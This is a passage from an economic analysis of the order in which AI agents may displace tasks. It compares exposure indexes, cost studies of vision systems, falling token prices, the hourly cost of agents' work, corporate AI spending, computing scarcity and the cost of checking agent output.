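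These percentages describe the models of early 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still rate tasks in similar ways. A 2025 index by Shao and colleagues uses a five-level scale to rate how much human involvement a task needs. Li and colleagues report that the index covers 844 tasks and draws on 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts. Shao and colleagues consider about 46 percent of the tasks ready for automation.

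### Ranking tasks by how hard they are for machines

An index based on what AI can do today goes out of date as AI improves. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to avoid this by having language models score about 19,000 O*NET tasks on four traits that should matter whatever the current technology:

- how much people differ in how well they do the task
- how much digital data AI could learn the task from
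- how far the task depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot easily put into words
- how much better suited the brain's way of doing the task is than a neural network's.

The first trait, large differences in ability between people, comes from Erdil's evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox. Nearly all healthy adults walk and see well, but people differ enormously at mathematics, and even the best are probably far from what is possible. Large differences therefore suggest that the human brain is poorly adapted to a task and that a machine could outperform it fairly easily. They are an imperfect sign because practice also creates differences. People vary at least as much at the violin as at algebra, even though playing the violin depends on fine motor control.

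In Schaal's index, management, technical and scientific occupations are the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. The scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, which Schaal takes as support for using AI as a rater. But language models rated the same short task descriptions for both indexes, so both could contain the same mistakes.

The rival view depends on a ranking of difficulty that stays accurate over time, and the record so far is poor. Schaal finds no positive correlation between the new index and those that researchers made before language models. Two of the older indexes, one based on patents and one on AI test results, have a correlation of only 0.31. Schaal's index may stay accurate for longer, but it is too recent to tell.

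### Exposure and pay

Exposure to language models generally rises with pay. O*NET sorts occupations into five zones by how much preparation they require, and median income rises from $30,230 in the lowest zone to $80,980 in the highest. Eloundou and colleagues find, on their middle measure of exposure, that no workers in the lowest zone were in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed. The share was 6 percent in the second zone, 11 percent in the third, 35 percent in the fourth and 26 percent in the fifth. Schaal also finds that better-paid occupations are more exposed, but adds that these occupations depend more on tacit knowledge, which may protect experienced staff.

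Because replacing better-paid people saves more, the cost hypothesis and the rival view both predict that agents will start with well-paid office work. Finding that they do would do little to show which view is right.

The views differ on tasks that are equally exposed but unequal in scale. A report that one clerk writes each month and a form that a thousand clerks fill in all day can both be labeled E1. The label does not account for the clerks' wages, the cost of setting up the AI or the accuracy their employer needs. It also does not distinguish displacement from assistance, because it measures time saved and a person may still be doing the task.

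### A bakery with five bakers

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, made the first detailed estimate of which exposed tasks would be worth automating across the U.S. economy. They studied computer vision (AI that interprets images) because its costs were better understood than those of language models. They read through O*NET and identified 414 tasks in non-farm businesses that computer vision might do, such as reading medical scans or checking that trays contain the right items.

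Their example is a small bakery where the bakers look over the ingredients to make sure nothing has spoiled. A camera and a trained model could do this instead. The checks make up about 6 percent of a baker's duties, and each of the five bakers earns $48,000 a year. The researchers' own summary of the study, *Which Tasks Are Cost-Effective to Automate with Computer Vision?* (2024), works out the potential saving:

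*$48,000 × 5 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year*.

To decide whether that is enough, Svanberg and colleagues add up four costs over the system's assumed five-year life: paying engineers to build and maintain it, collecting example images, training the model on them, and running it. They discount future costs and savings by 5 percent a year.

Engineering is by far the largest cost for a small firm. The estimate is $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, or about $2.87 million over the five years. The bakers' time on this task over the same period is worth about $95,000, including benefits. A bakery would need 152 bakers for the value of the time saved to cover the engineering cost alone.

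Svanberg and colleagues price computing at 40 cents an hour and assume that the system needs as many hours as the five bakers spent on the checks, which they consider an overestimate. This comes to 600 hours and $240 a year, about 1 percent of what the bakers' time costs. The cost ratio in the break-even condition given earlier is therefore about 0.01, and the setup cost is the only obstacle.

Across the economy, 36 percent of jobs include at least one exposed vision task, but only 8 percent include one that would be worth automating. Tasks worth automating account for 23 percent of what employers pay for vision tasks. Firm size explains most of the gap. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, bigger than over 99.9 percent of U.S. firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. In Stackpole's article *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?*,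 Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, says a task usually has too few workers doing it to justify the cost of a system.

Lower system costs make fewer additional tasks worth automating than one might expect, because tasks vary so much in size. Some would not justify a $1,000 system, while others would justify one that cost $100 million. When Svanberg and colleagues varied one assumption at a time, including an 80 percent cut in engineering costs, the tasks worth automating never accounted for more than 33 percent of pay. They projected that this share would reach half by 2026 if system costs halved every year, but would still be below half in 2042 if costs fell 10 percent a year.

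The engineering cost is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from a single project, which did not involve images, in which IBM helped a client forecast demand. Svanberg and colleagues apply the figure to all 414 tasks. If some tasks need much less engineering than others, both the total and the order in which tasks become worth automating could change.

The paper also compared its results with unemployment in the United States from 2010 to 2020. Together, exposure to computer vision and a score for how close each task was to being worth automating explained 10.9 percent of the variation in unemployment risk, compared with 10.7 percent for the best of the older indexes. But the paper entered both measures at once, so the comparison does not show whether adding costs explains more than exposure alone, which a test of the hypothesis would require.

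### When partial automation is cheapest

In that study, a firm either automated a task or left it to people. Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, add the option of partial automation. They study 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations. In 2023 they surveyed 3,778 people about how often workers make mistakes at each task, to find out how accurate a system would have to be. They call the respondents domain experts, but recruited them through an online survey platform and relied on them to say which jobs they knew.

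GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then estimated how complicated each task was, and five researchers checked its answers. A truck driver inspecting a vehicle, for example, makes up to 20 separate checks, each with two possible results. A zoologist identifying an animal makes a single judgment but may have to choose among 500 species.

Let *W* be what the firm pays people for a task, *v* the fraction of the task that depends on sight, *r* the fraction of that visual work that AI takes over, and *K* the cost of the AI system. The firm's total cost is

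*W × (1 − v × r) + K*.

A more accurate system raises both *r* and *K*, and the firm chooses the accuracy that makes the total as low as possible.

To estimate *r*, Li and colleagues measure how much uncertainty AI removes. Suppose a spare part could be any of 16 equally likely types. A person could identify it with four yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the possibilities. If AI narrows the choice to two types, only one question is left, so AI has done three-quarters of the work. In general,

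*r = (H₀ − H₁) / (H₀ − H₂)*,

where *H₀* is the uncertainty at the start, *H₁* is what remains after the AI has looked, and *H₂* is what remains when a worker does the task with the usual number of mistakes. In the example, these are 4, 1 and 0. If the AI is as accurate as the worker, *r* equals 1 and the visual work is fully automated.

The formula assumes that working time falls in proportion to uncertainty. Psychologists found such a relationship in the 1950s for simple choices made in seconds or less. It may not hold for a radiologist, who might look at the whole scan again before trusting the AI's short list. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions did not always make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate.

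To estimate *K*, the researchers trained an image model in 80 setups, varying the amount of data, the size of the model and the number of categories it had to tell apart. With two categories, a small system could replace 80 percent of the labor, and one with four times the data and about a hundred times the training computation could replace 91 percent. With 500 categories, the same increase raised the figure from 35 to 75 percent. The last few percentage points of automation are therefore very expensive, and a firm may do better to leave that work to people.

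The table shows how this can lead to three different decisions. The system costs are invented, all the work is visual, and running costs are left out. Each total is the system's cost plus pay for any work people still do.

| Work done by AI | Cost of the system | Total if pay is $0.3 million | Total if pay is $1 million | Total if pay is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | **$0.30 million** | $1.00 million | $100 million |
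| 80% | $0.35 million | $0.41 million | **$0.55 million** | $20.35 million |
| 95% | $0.60 million | $0.62 million | $0.65 million | $5.60 million |
| 100% | $1.50 million | $1.50 million | $1.50 million | **$1.50 million** |

How much of a task a firm should automate depends on what it pays for the work, even when the AI is equally capable. If the firm pays $0.3 million, it should leave the task to people. If it pays $1 million, it should automate 80 percent of it, because a better system would cost more than it saved. If it pays $100 million, the last 5 percent of the work costs $5 million in pay, so full automation is cheapest.

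### One firm or the whole economy

Li and colleagues find the same pattern in their estimates. If each firm has to develop its own system, 10.8 percent of the pay for exposed vision work is worth automating, most of it through partial automation. If one system for each task could serve the whole economy, the figure would be 99.6 percent, nearly all of it through full automation.

| Share of exposed pay worth automating | Full automation | Partial automation | Total |
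|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm has its own system | 2.4% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| One system serves the whole economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 99.6% |

Very few employers account for the 10.8 percent. More than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing, because engineering alone costs about $3.5 million over five years, or $767,000 a year. Even in the economy-wide case, AI would take over work that accounts for less than 4 percent of all U.S. pay, since most jobs involve little work that a vision system could do.

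Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest choice in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only when firms develop systems separately. When firms share a system, partial automation is rare, and AI does nearly all the visual work where it occurs. If one system served each industry group (a narrow category in industry statistics), AI would do an average of 93 percent of the visual work in the partly automated cases.

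They also suggest that partial automation explains why AI tends to assist workers rather than displace them, but their model does not show this. It holds the amount of work fixed and counts savings on wages as the only benefit, so the firm stops paying for every hour of work that AI takes over. A factory with 100 inspectors that automated 80 percent of their work would need only 20 of them, unless it found other work for the rest.

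Sharing only within an industry group captures most of the gain from sharing, raising the share of pay worth automating from 10.8 to 96.7 percent. Svanberg and colleagues had also found a large effect, with 88 percent worth automating if one system served the whole economy, but they doubted that suppliers would reach that scale soon. Tasks that look alike in O*NET can differ in practice, as reading X-rays for broken bones differs from reading ultrasound images for cancer. Firms may refuse to share their images, and suppliers have to win over customers one at a time.

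### Which condition the results support

These results support the second half of the hypothesis only in part. A task has to employ enough people to repay the setup cost, but when computing is rented, it hardly matters whether the work is steady. Svanberg and colleagues found that tripling the price of computing barely changed their estimates. They acknowledge that a vision system could easily work an extra shift and that people can do other jobs when there is little to inspect. To allow for such differences, they doubled the value of the AI's work, which raised the share of pay worth automating only from 23 to 30 percent.

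Neither study tests labor cost share. Both compare the cost of the system with the wages paid for the task, so the price of the bakery's ingredients does not affect the result. Neither counts savings on materials.

Sharing can also remove most of the effect of cost on the order in which tasks are automated. When 97 percent of exposed pay is worth automating, knowing that a task is worth automating doesn't help much in predicting whether it will be among the first. The order would then depend on which systems suppliers build first. They could start with the tasks that have the largest total wage bills or the ones that are easiest for AI.

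The results also make it hard to separate cost from ability. In a Brookings account, some of the same researchers argue that AI could reach almost any level of performance at some price, so a task that AI cannot yet do is one where good enough AI would cost too much. On this view, difficulty affects the order of displacement by raising the setup cost. Li and colleagues estimate that vision systems shared within an industry group could take over 24 percent of airport security screeners' work time but only 6 percent of zoologists'. The screeners' tasks involve at most 15 categories per judgment and the zoologists' more than 250. This result fits either explanation, since the zoologists' tasks are both harder for AI and more expensive to automate.

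Both studies also calculate what firms would gain from automating. The results show the order in which firms would automate tasks if they decided based on cost, but neither study observes whether firms decide this way.

### From vision systems to general agents

A firm that wants one of these vision systems has to pay to train it for the task. The developer of a general agent has already trained the underlying model and spreads the expense over all its customers, but each firm still pays for the rest of the setup. Agents' training costs therefore resemble the economy-wide case, while their other setup costs resemble the firm-by-firm case.

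The closest comparison is Svanberg and colleagues' low-cost case, which assumes free data and computing and a small engineering team costing $165,000 up front and $122,840 a year for maintenance. In that case, tasks accounting for 49 percent of vision pay would be worth automating firm by firm. Many tasks were still too small to be worth automating, even without training costs.

The table applies different setup costs to the bakery. It spreads each cost over five years and excludes data, training and running costs. The last row uses the setup cost from the earlier agent examples.

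| | Setup cost per year | Bakers needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | $767,000 | 184 |
| Svanberg and colleagues, main case | $631,000 | 152 |
| Svanberg and colleagues, low-cost case | $159,000 | 39 |
| Agent in the earlier examples | $30,000 | 8 |

At $30,000 a year, the bakery with five bakers would still not automate the checks, but one with eight would. As setup gets cheaper, fewer employers have too little volume to justify automating, and the order in which tasks are displaced depends more on other factors.

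Svanberg and colleagues expected language models to need less customizing than vision models, because language skills transfer better between settings and firms already have plenty of text to train on. They still thought firms would have to train models on specialized knowledge. In one of their case studies, a manufacturer wanted AI to recognize its own spare parts in customers' photographs, which no general model would have learned to do. An agent that can search the parts catalog may not need that training, though someone has to give it access and check that it picks the right parts. Svanberg and colleagues left open how many language tasks need no extra training, and the more there are, the less well their results apply to agents.

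The case for lasting partial automation applies less well to general AI agents. Li and colleagues argue that it should apply to language models, because their accuracy also becomes steadily more expensive to improve. But the developer pays for that improvement and sells the result to all its customers, and the paper's estimates show that full automation is usually cheapest at that scale. A firm that uses a general agent doesn't decide how much accuracy to train into it. If people still do part of the task, this is more likely because the agent can't yet do that part reliably, and a better model could change that without any new investment by the firm.

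Agents also cost more to run than the vision model studied by Svanberg and colleagues, who calculate that one hour on a modest chip, costing 34 cents, is enough for the model to examine about 50 million images. An agent uses a far larger model and may take many steps per task, so its running cost can be a substantial fraction of a worker's pay. The hourly wage can then decide whether an agent is worth using at all, whereas in the bakery it made little difference except through the total wage bill.

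## What does an AI agent's work cost next to a person's?

AI gets cheaper to run every few months, but some companies spend more on it than on their staff.

### Falling prices and rising spending

The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI, covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

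Meanwhile, *The Price of Progress* reports that the price of running the best models rises between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because they are bigger and reason longer before answering. Ord reports in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that over seven years, the models grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold.

Both trends can hold because they apply to different tasks. Suppose an agent does a one-hour task for $4 this year. A year from now, a newer agent does the same task for about 30 cents, a 13-fold drop. But firms also give the best agents eight-hour tasks at $32 each, so spending per task on the hardest work has risen eightfold.

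Neither trend shows whether agents are getting cheaper relative to people. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, an agent does the one-hour task this year for 3.3 percent of what the engineer would be paid for it. The eight-hour task will have the same ratio next year, so the relative cost of the hardest work doesn't change.

### How fast the price falls for buyers

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks list prices across the whole market and uses benchmark scores to adjust for capability. This covers more than the cheapest model that can pass a test, which most firms don't buy. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a token at constant capability fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. The prices of existing models barely moved, so the fall came from new models that were more capable for about the same price. It came in bursts, with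 no clear fall in the first half of 2026.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives more weight to the models that customers use most and finds that the price for a given model quality fell 71 percent a year. The average price buyers paid fell only 17 percent a year, so they took most of the gain as better models rather than cheaper tokens.

These two figures are prices per token, but a task can take more tokens than before. Zhu also looked at the price of a completed task and could not show that it had fallen. That result doesn't contradict the 13-fold figure, because the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026 and the data included only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest prices.

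The rate at which the cost of running an agent falls matters for the order of displacement. In an earlier example, two tasks had the same total cost, but labor made up 90 percent of the cost for one and 40 percent for the other. The first became worth automating when the cost ratio fell to two-thirds, and the second when it fell to a quarter. The table shows how long the second task would lag behind the first at each of the three rates.

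| Source of the rate | Fall in price per year | Lag between the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 40% | 23 months |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 71% | 10 months |
| Roodman and Bye | 92% (13-fold) | 5 months |

A two-year lag would be easy to see in employment records, but other differences between firms, such as when their software contracts come up for renewal, could hide a five-month lag.

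Prices also fall fastest just after AI first reaches a level of performance. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost drops by 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. At the early rate, an agent that costs twice as much as a person when it first manages a task would cost less than a quarter as much as the person six months later. This favors the rival view, because AI's running cost would delay displacement only briefly.

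### Ord's hourly rates

A fast-falling price could still start far above a person's pay. Ord estimated the price of an agent's work on software tasks using a chart from METR, a research organization that tests AI agents. The chart shows each model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at half the tasks that take a software engineer two hours.

The chart shows how each model's time horizon grows as METR lets it spend more. For people the relationship is simple, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. For models, extra spending buys a lot at first and then less and less. Ord divides the spending by the horizon it achieves:

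*hourly cost = spending per task / time horizon*.

An "hour" here is an hour of the engineer's work, however long the agent takes. Ord calls the point where the hourly cost is lowest the model's sweet spot. He also marks a saturation point, where a 10 percent increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1 percent.

| Model and task | Cost per hour of human work | Compared with an engineer at $120 |
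|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4, start of its plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3, full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 292% |

Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that part of the progress METR records comes from spending that businesses could not justify. If so, people would keep doing a task for some time after an agent first managed it, as the cost hypothesis predicts.

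He doubted some of the prices. METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an older, expensive model, so the true figures could be several times lower. The rising trend depends heavily on two of those newer models, o3 and GPT-5.

### What individual runs cost

The larger problem is that Ord's formula uses the most an agent is allowed to spend on any one task, and most successful runs cost far less.

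Suppose an agent always costs $5 for each hour of human work, so a four-hour task costs $20. With a limit of $20 per task, it completes most of the one-hour tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and a few of the four-hour tasks. Its time horizon is two hours, and Ord's formula gives $20 / 2 = $10 an hour, twice the true cost. The estimate is too high because the limit has to cover four-hour tasks, but the formula divides it by the two-hour time horizon.

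METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of every length, so a few successes on very long tasks raise the whole curve. For GPT-5, raising the limit above $10 mainly added successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours, which lifted the horizon from about two hours toward three and a half.

METR's records of individual runs give a more direct measure. Each run's cost, calculated by multiplying its tokens by the model's price, can be compared with what a person would charge for the same task. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while an engineer at Ord's rate would charge $120 to $240. Across successive leading models, successful runs on tasks near the model's time horizon cost roughly 3 percent of the human price, with no upward trend. A version of Ord's calculation on the same data gives hourly costs 9 to 64 times the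 median.

The objection to Ord is right about the level of costs. A customer pays for the tokens an agent uses, not for the limit, so his hourly rates don't describe what any set of tasks would cost. But 3 percent is probably too low, because it counts only successful runs, and at any given length agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks. Half the runs at a model's time horizon fail, so the firm pays 6 percent of the human price for each success if a failed run costs as much as a successful one, and 33 percent if it costs ten times as much. Counting failures raised the median noticeably for o1 and o3, whose unfinished tasks were expensive, but hardly changed it for most other models.

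The calculation also assumes that runs contain equal numbers of input and output tokens, though output tokens cost several times as much. METR recorded exact costs for a few runs, and the estimates based on this assumption were reasonably close.

One test of whether costs are rising sets a spending limit for each task, such as 1/32 of the human price, and counts any run that exceeds it as a failure. This test doesn't depend on selecting successful runs. If progress had come from heavier spending, time horizons would grow more slowly under a tight limit. Since 2024, they have doubled about every three months with a limit of 1/32 of the human price, with a limit of 1/4, and with no limit. A few expensive models fail under the strictest limit, but others replace them quickly enough to sustain the trend. Ord's claim that hourly costs are rising therefore looks wrong, at least for these tasks.

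His chart still shows that agents, unlike people, get less from each additional dollar as they approach their limits. A firm that uses an agent for work at the edge of the agent's ability may pay many times the usual rate.

If an agent costs about 3 percent as much as a person for the same work, that ratio hardly affects which tasks agents displace first. On a task with a yearly wage bill of $90,000, an agent would save $87,300 before setup costs at a ratio of 3 percent, and $81,000 at 10 percent. Whether automation saves money then depends almost entirely on the wage bill and the setup cost.

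But the ratio is low partly because engineers are well paid. Three percent of an engineer's $120 an hour is $3.60. If an agent needed the same computing to do an hour of work for someone who earns $15, the ratio would be 24 percent. The agent would still be much cheaper, but a firm would need more hours of work to recover the setup cost. METR's tasks are also mostly well-defined software problems, so the ratio could be higher in other work.

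### Work that has no finish line

Some tasks have no definite end. An engineer can keep making a program faster, for example, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Comparing the cost of a finished task makes no sense for this kind of work, because how much gets done depends on how much the firm spends.

The expenditure horizon is a measure designed for such work. It is the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. Below it, the agent gives more for the money, and above it people do. If *a(B)* is the percentage improvement an agent achieves with a budget of *B* dollars, and people need *H* dollars for each 1 percent, the expenditure horizon is the budget at which

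*a(B) = B / H*.

In 2026 researchers measured it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate *H*, the researchers interviewed two leading contestants and asked a language model to judge the effort behind every record. The results suggested that each further 1 percent cut in training time took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The estimate leaves out most of the time contestants spent thinking about the problem generally, and all the work of the scientists whose papers they used.

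Six AI models then tried to beat a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend over five days. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of zero, because their apparent gains were random variation in training times. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 second at $2,300. Developers have released stronger models since, so these horizons are probably out of date.

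The estimates depend heavily on what people's work costs.

| Cost of a 1% gain by people | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The speedrun's maintainer also judged some of the agents' changes too fragile to keep. The acceptable ones accounted for about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's.

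A firm could not avoid the expenditure horizon by running the agent twice on small budgets, because an agent that finds only certain kinds of improvement will mostly find the same ones again. The cheapest approach is a form of partial automation in which the firm starts with the agent and switches to people as soon as the next dollar would buy more improvement from them. That point comes well before the agent reaches its horizon.

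Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. The agents had 32 chips available at all times and tried hundreds of variations. The two contestants had set 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all of theirs. One said ideas were scarcer than computing. A better-designed test might have made the agents' experiments much cheaper, but the researchers doubted this would change the horizons dramatically.

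If 80 percent of the $3,300 that Opus 4.8 spent by its expenditure horizon went to experiments, its tokens cost $660. A firm that compared only token costs with wages would calculate a cost ratio of 0.2, even though the agent's full cost was the same as people's.

The speedrun therefore complicates using labor cost share as a predictor. When people did the work, nearly all the cost was their time, so the cost hypothesis would put the speedrun among the first tasks that agents take over. But the agents replaced that time mainly with chips, and labor cost share doesn't account for how much more of the other inputs an agent might use.

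### Token bills larger than payroll

*AI can cost more than human workers now* (Axios, April 2026) quoted Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, saying that computing cost his team far more than its employees did. Uber's chief technology officer had already used up the company's AI budget for the year. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) mentions users with monthly token bills above $150,000 and a software engineer in Stockholm who thought he spent more than his salary on Anthropic's Claude.

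These bills are consistent with a cost ratio of 3 percent because they are totals, and a cheap task can add up to a large bill if agents do it often enough. Suppose an engineer who costs $224,000 a year, or about $4,300 a week, keeps eight agents running day and night. If each agent does an hour's worth of engineering every hour, at $3.60, their tokens cost about $4,800 a week. That is more than the engineer costs, but the agents do the work of 34 engineers.

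An AI bill that exceeds payroll therefore doesn't show that people would have been cheaper. The firm would need to know what it would have paid people for the same results, and whether it wanted all of those results. Some of the work probably had little value. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon pushed its employees to use as many tokens as possible, and that a Meta employee built a leaderboard of the heaviest users. People competing to use tokens have no reason to skip work nobody needs.

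Catanzaro's team is also unusual. As Tom's Hardware points out, it helps build Nvidia's own AI models, which takes enormous amounts of computing however many people work on them. Anthropic also builds its own models. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, estimates in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* that Anthropic spends 2.3 times as much on computing as on payroll, but that includes the cost of training models, so an AI developer's spending on chips is more like a laboratory's spending on equipment than the cost of replacing staff.

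Other firms spend much less. *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026) cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing that the top 1 percent of firms spend $7,500 a month on AI for each employee, while the median firm spends $11.38. The top firms' spending comes to $90,000 per employee a year, or 40 percent of the $224,000 that Tunguz gives as the full cost of a senior engineer. The median firm's comes to $137 a year, less than the cost of two hours of the engineer's time.

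Even for heavy users, large companies usually spend less on tokens than on pay. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 in tokens a day, about a third of the daily pay of an engineer earning $224,000 a year. By June 2026, companies had begun to set limits. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) names Meta, Uber and AT&T. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) puts Uber's limit at $1,500 a month for each employee, about 8 percent of the same engineer's pay.

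An employee with a monthly limit like Uber's $1,500 has to choose the tasks that save the most for each dollar of tokens, while an employee with no limit can give an agent any task that saves more than it costs.

### When computing runs short

The whole economy faces the same choice if there are too few chips. Suppose an agent saves $60 in wages by settling a billing dispute, which takes one unit of computing, and $100 by testing a software update, which takes five. With ten units, a firm could save $600 by settling ten disputes or $200 by testing two updates, so it should settle disputes first and test updates only if it has computing left over.

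Firms that rent computing reach the same result through its price. If a task saves *W* in wages and needs *c* units of computing at a price of *p* each, the firm gains

*W − p × c*

before setup costs.

| Price of a unit | Gain from settling a dispute | Gain from testing an update |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $55 | $75 |
| $10 | $50 | $50 |
| $15 | $45 | $25 |
| $25 | $35 | $25 loss |

When computing is cheap, automating either task saves money, and automating update testing saves more each time. As computing becomes scarce, its price rises, and above $20 a unit firms stop using agents to test updates. The computing goes to disputes instead, which remain worth automating until the price reaches $60 a unit.

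So when computing is scarce, agents should first take over the tasks with the highest *W / c*, the wages saved per unit of computing. These tasks also have the lowest cost ratio, since the ratio is *p × c / W*. As in the basic rule for automation, labor cost share does not affect the order. The total wage bill matters only because a task has to save enough to repay its setup cost and because a task with few cases can use only a little computing.

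This ranking puts well-paid work that needs little computing first. It also combines the cost hypothesis with the rival view, because a task that is hard for AI usually takes a bigger model, more reasoning or more attempts, all of which raise *c*. Scarce computing therefore delays the displacement of hard tasks even after agents can do them, unless the people who do them are paid enough to offset the higher *c*.

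An agent's work also costs more when it has to read more. Epoch AI estimated that the Nvidia chips of one recent generation, running a large model, could write about 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only about 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens. By that estimate, each token an agent writes takes roughly 40 times as much computing when it has to keep a long case file or a large program in view. Agents would then displace the work of answering short letters before equally well-paid work on long files.

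It is uncertain whether computing will be scarce enough for this to matter. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. It expected a shortage to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users toward smaller ones. But supply may be growing faster. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

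*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips produced from 2025 through 2027. It calculates the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits AI chip production, and multiplies that by the number of agents each chip could run at once. Agents using today's most capable models, running nonstop, would supply as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would supply as many hours as 8 billion workers.

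Developers need much of that computing for research and training, so Li and Bye assume in estimating revenue that only 20 percent serves paying customers. On that assumption, the most capable agents would supply the hours of 28 million to 140 million workers, and customers all over the world would compete for them. The cheaper agents would supply the hours of 1.6 billion workers. These figures measure only hours, although agents often work faster than people and the quality of their work varies. Delays in building data centers could also keep some of the chips out of use.

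If these estimates are roughly right, a computing shortage would mainly affect tasks that only the best models can do. Routine forms and simple letters could move to cheaper models, where there would be computing to spare, so the wages saved per unit of computing would hardly affect when firms automated them. For harder work, such as writing complex software or analyzing a large lawsuit, firms would have to outbid one another, which would favor high-wage tasks.

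The economist Pascual Restrepo has modeled a long run in which computers can do all valuable work and computing keeps growing. In his model, a person's wage settles at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. People could then keep doing tasks that machines can do, because the computing would be worth more elsewhere.

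## How do failures, checking and adjoining work change the order?

Computing is often a small part of a firm's cost of using an agent. Someone also has to check the work and redo it if it's wrong. Two tasks with the same wages and cost ratio can need very different amounts of checking and rework.

### The cost of a correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of an attempt, *a*, by its chance of success, *p*:

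*cost-of-pass = a / p*.

An agent that costs $2 an attempt and succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so each success costs $4. The formula assumes that the chance of success, *p*, is the same for every attempt. If the agent can't do the task, *p* is zero and trying again only wastes money.

The main results in *Cost-of-Pass* leave out the cost of checking, and Erol and colleagues show that this can be misleading. They had a small model pick answers at random on a multiple-choice science test. About a quarter of its guesses should be right, so a correct answer cost only $0.0002. The best real model came to about $8 a question, including an expert's fee where the model was no use. But nobody could use the random guesses without an expert to identify the correct ones.

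### Adding a person to check

Let *c* be the cost of checking one attempt and *h* the cost of having a person do the task. If a person redoes everything that fails the check, the task costs an average of

*a + c + (1 − p) × h*.

This is less than *h* when

*a + c < p × h*.

If a task costs $60 by hand and the agent gets it right half the time, using the agent saves money only if an attempt and its check together cost less than $30. The limit per attempt is the same if the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, as long as every attempt has the same chance of success.

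If the checker earns as much as the person who would otherwise do the task, the rule can be expressed in minutes. The table is for a task that takes an hour by hand, at an assumed cost ratio of 3 percent.

| Agent's chance of success | Longest check that still saves money |
|---|---|
| 30% | 16 minutes |
| 50% | 28 minutes |
| 80% | 46 minutes |
| 95% | 55 minutes |

Work that is quick to check, such as a program that has to pass automatic tests, can therefore go to agents early, even if they often get it wrong. A summary of a long contract can be slow to check, because the checker may have to read the whole contract. Cheaper computing hardly helps with the contract, because even if the agent cost nothing to run, each limit in the table would rise by less than two minutes.

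Many firms also check people's work. If a supervisor already reads every letter before it goes out, the agent adds only the cost of any extra reading its letters need.

A firm can also skip the check and put up with the mistakes. If each mistake costs *D*, the agent is cheaper than a person when

*a + (1 − p) × D < h*.

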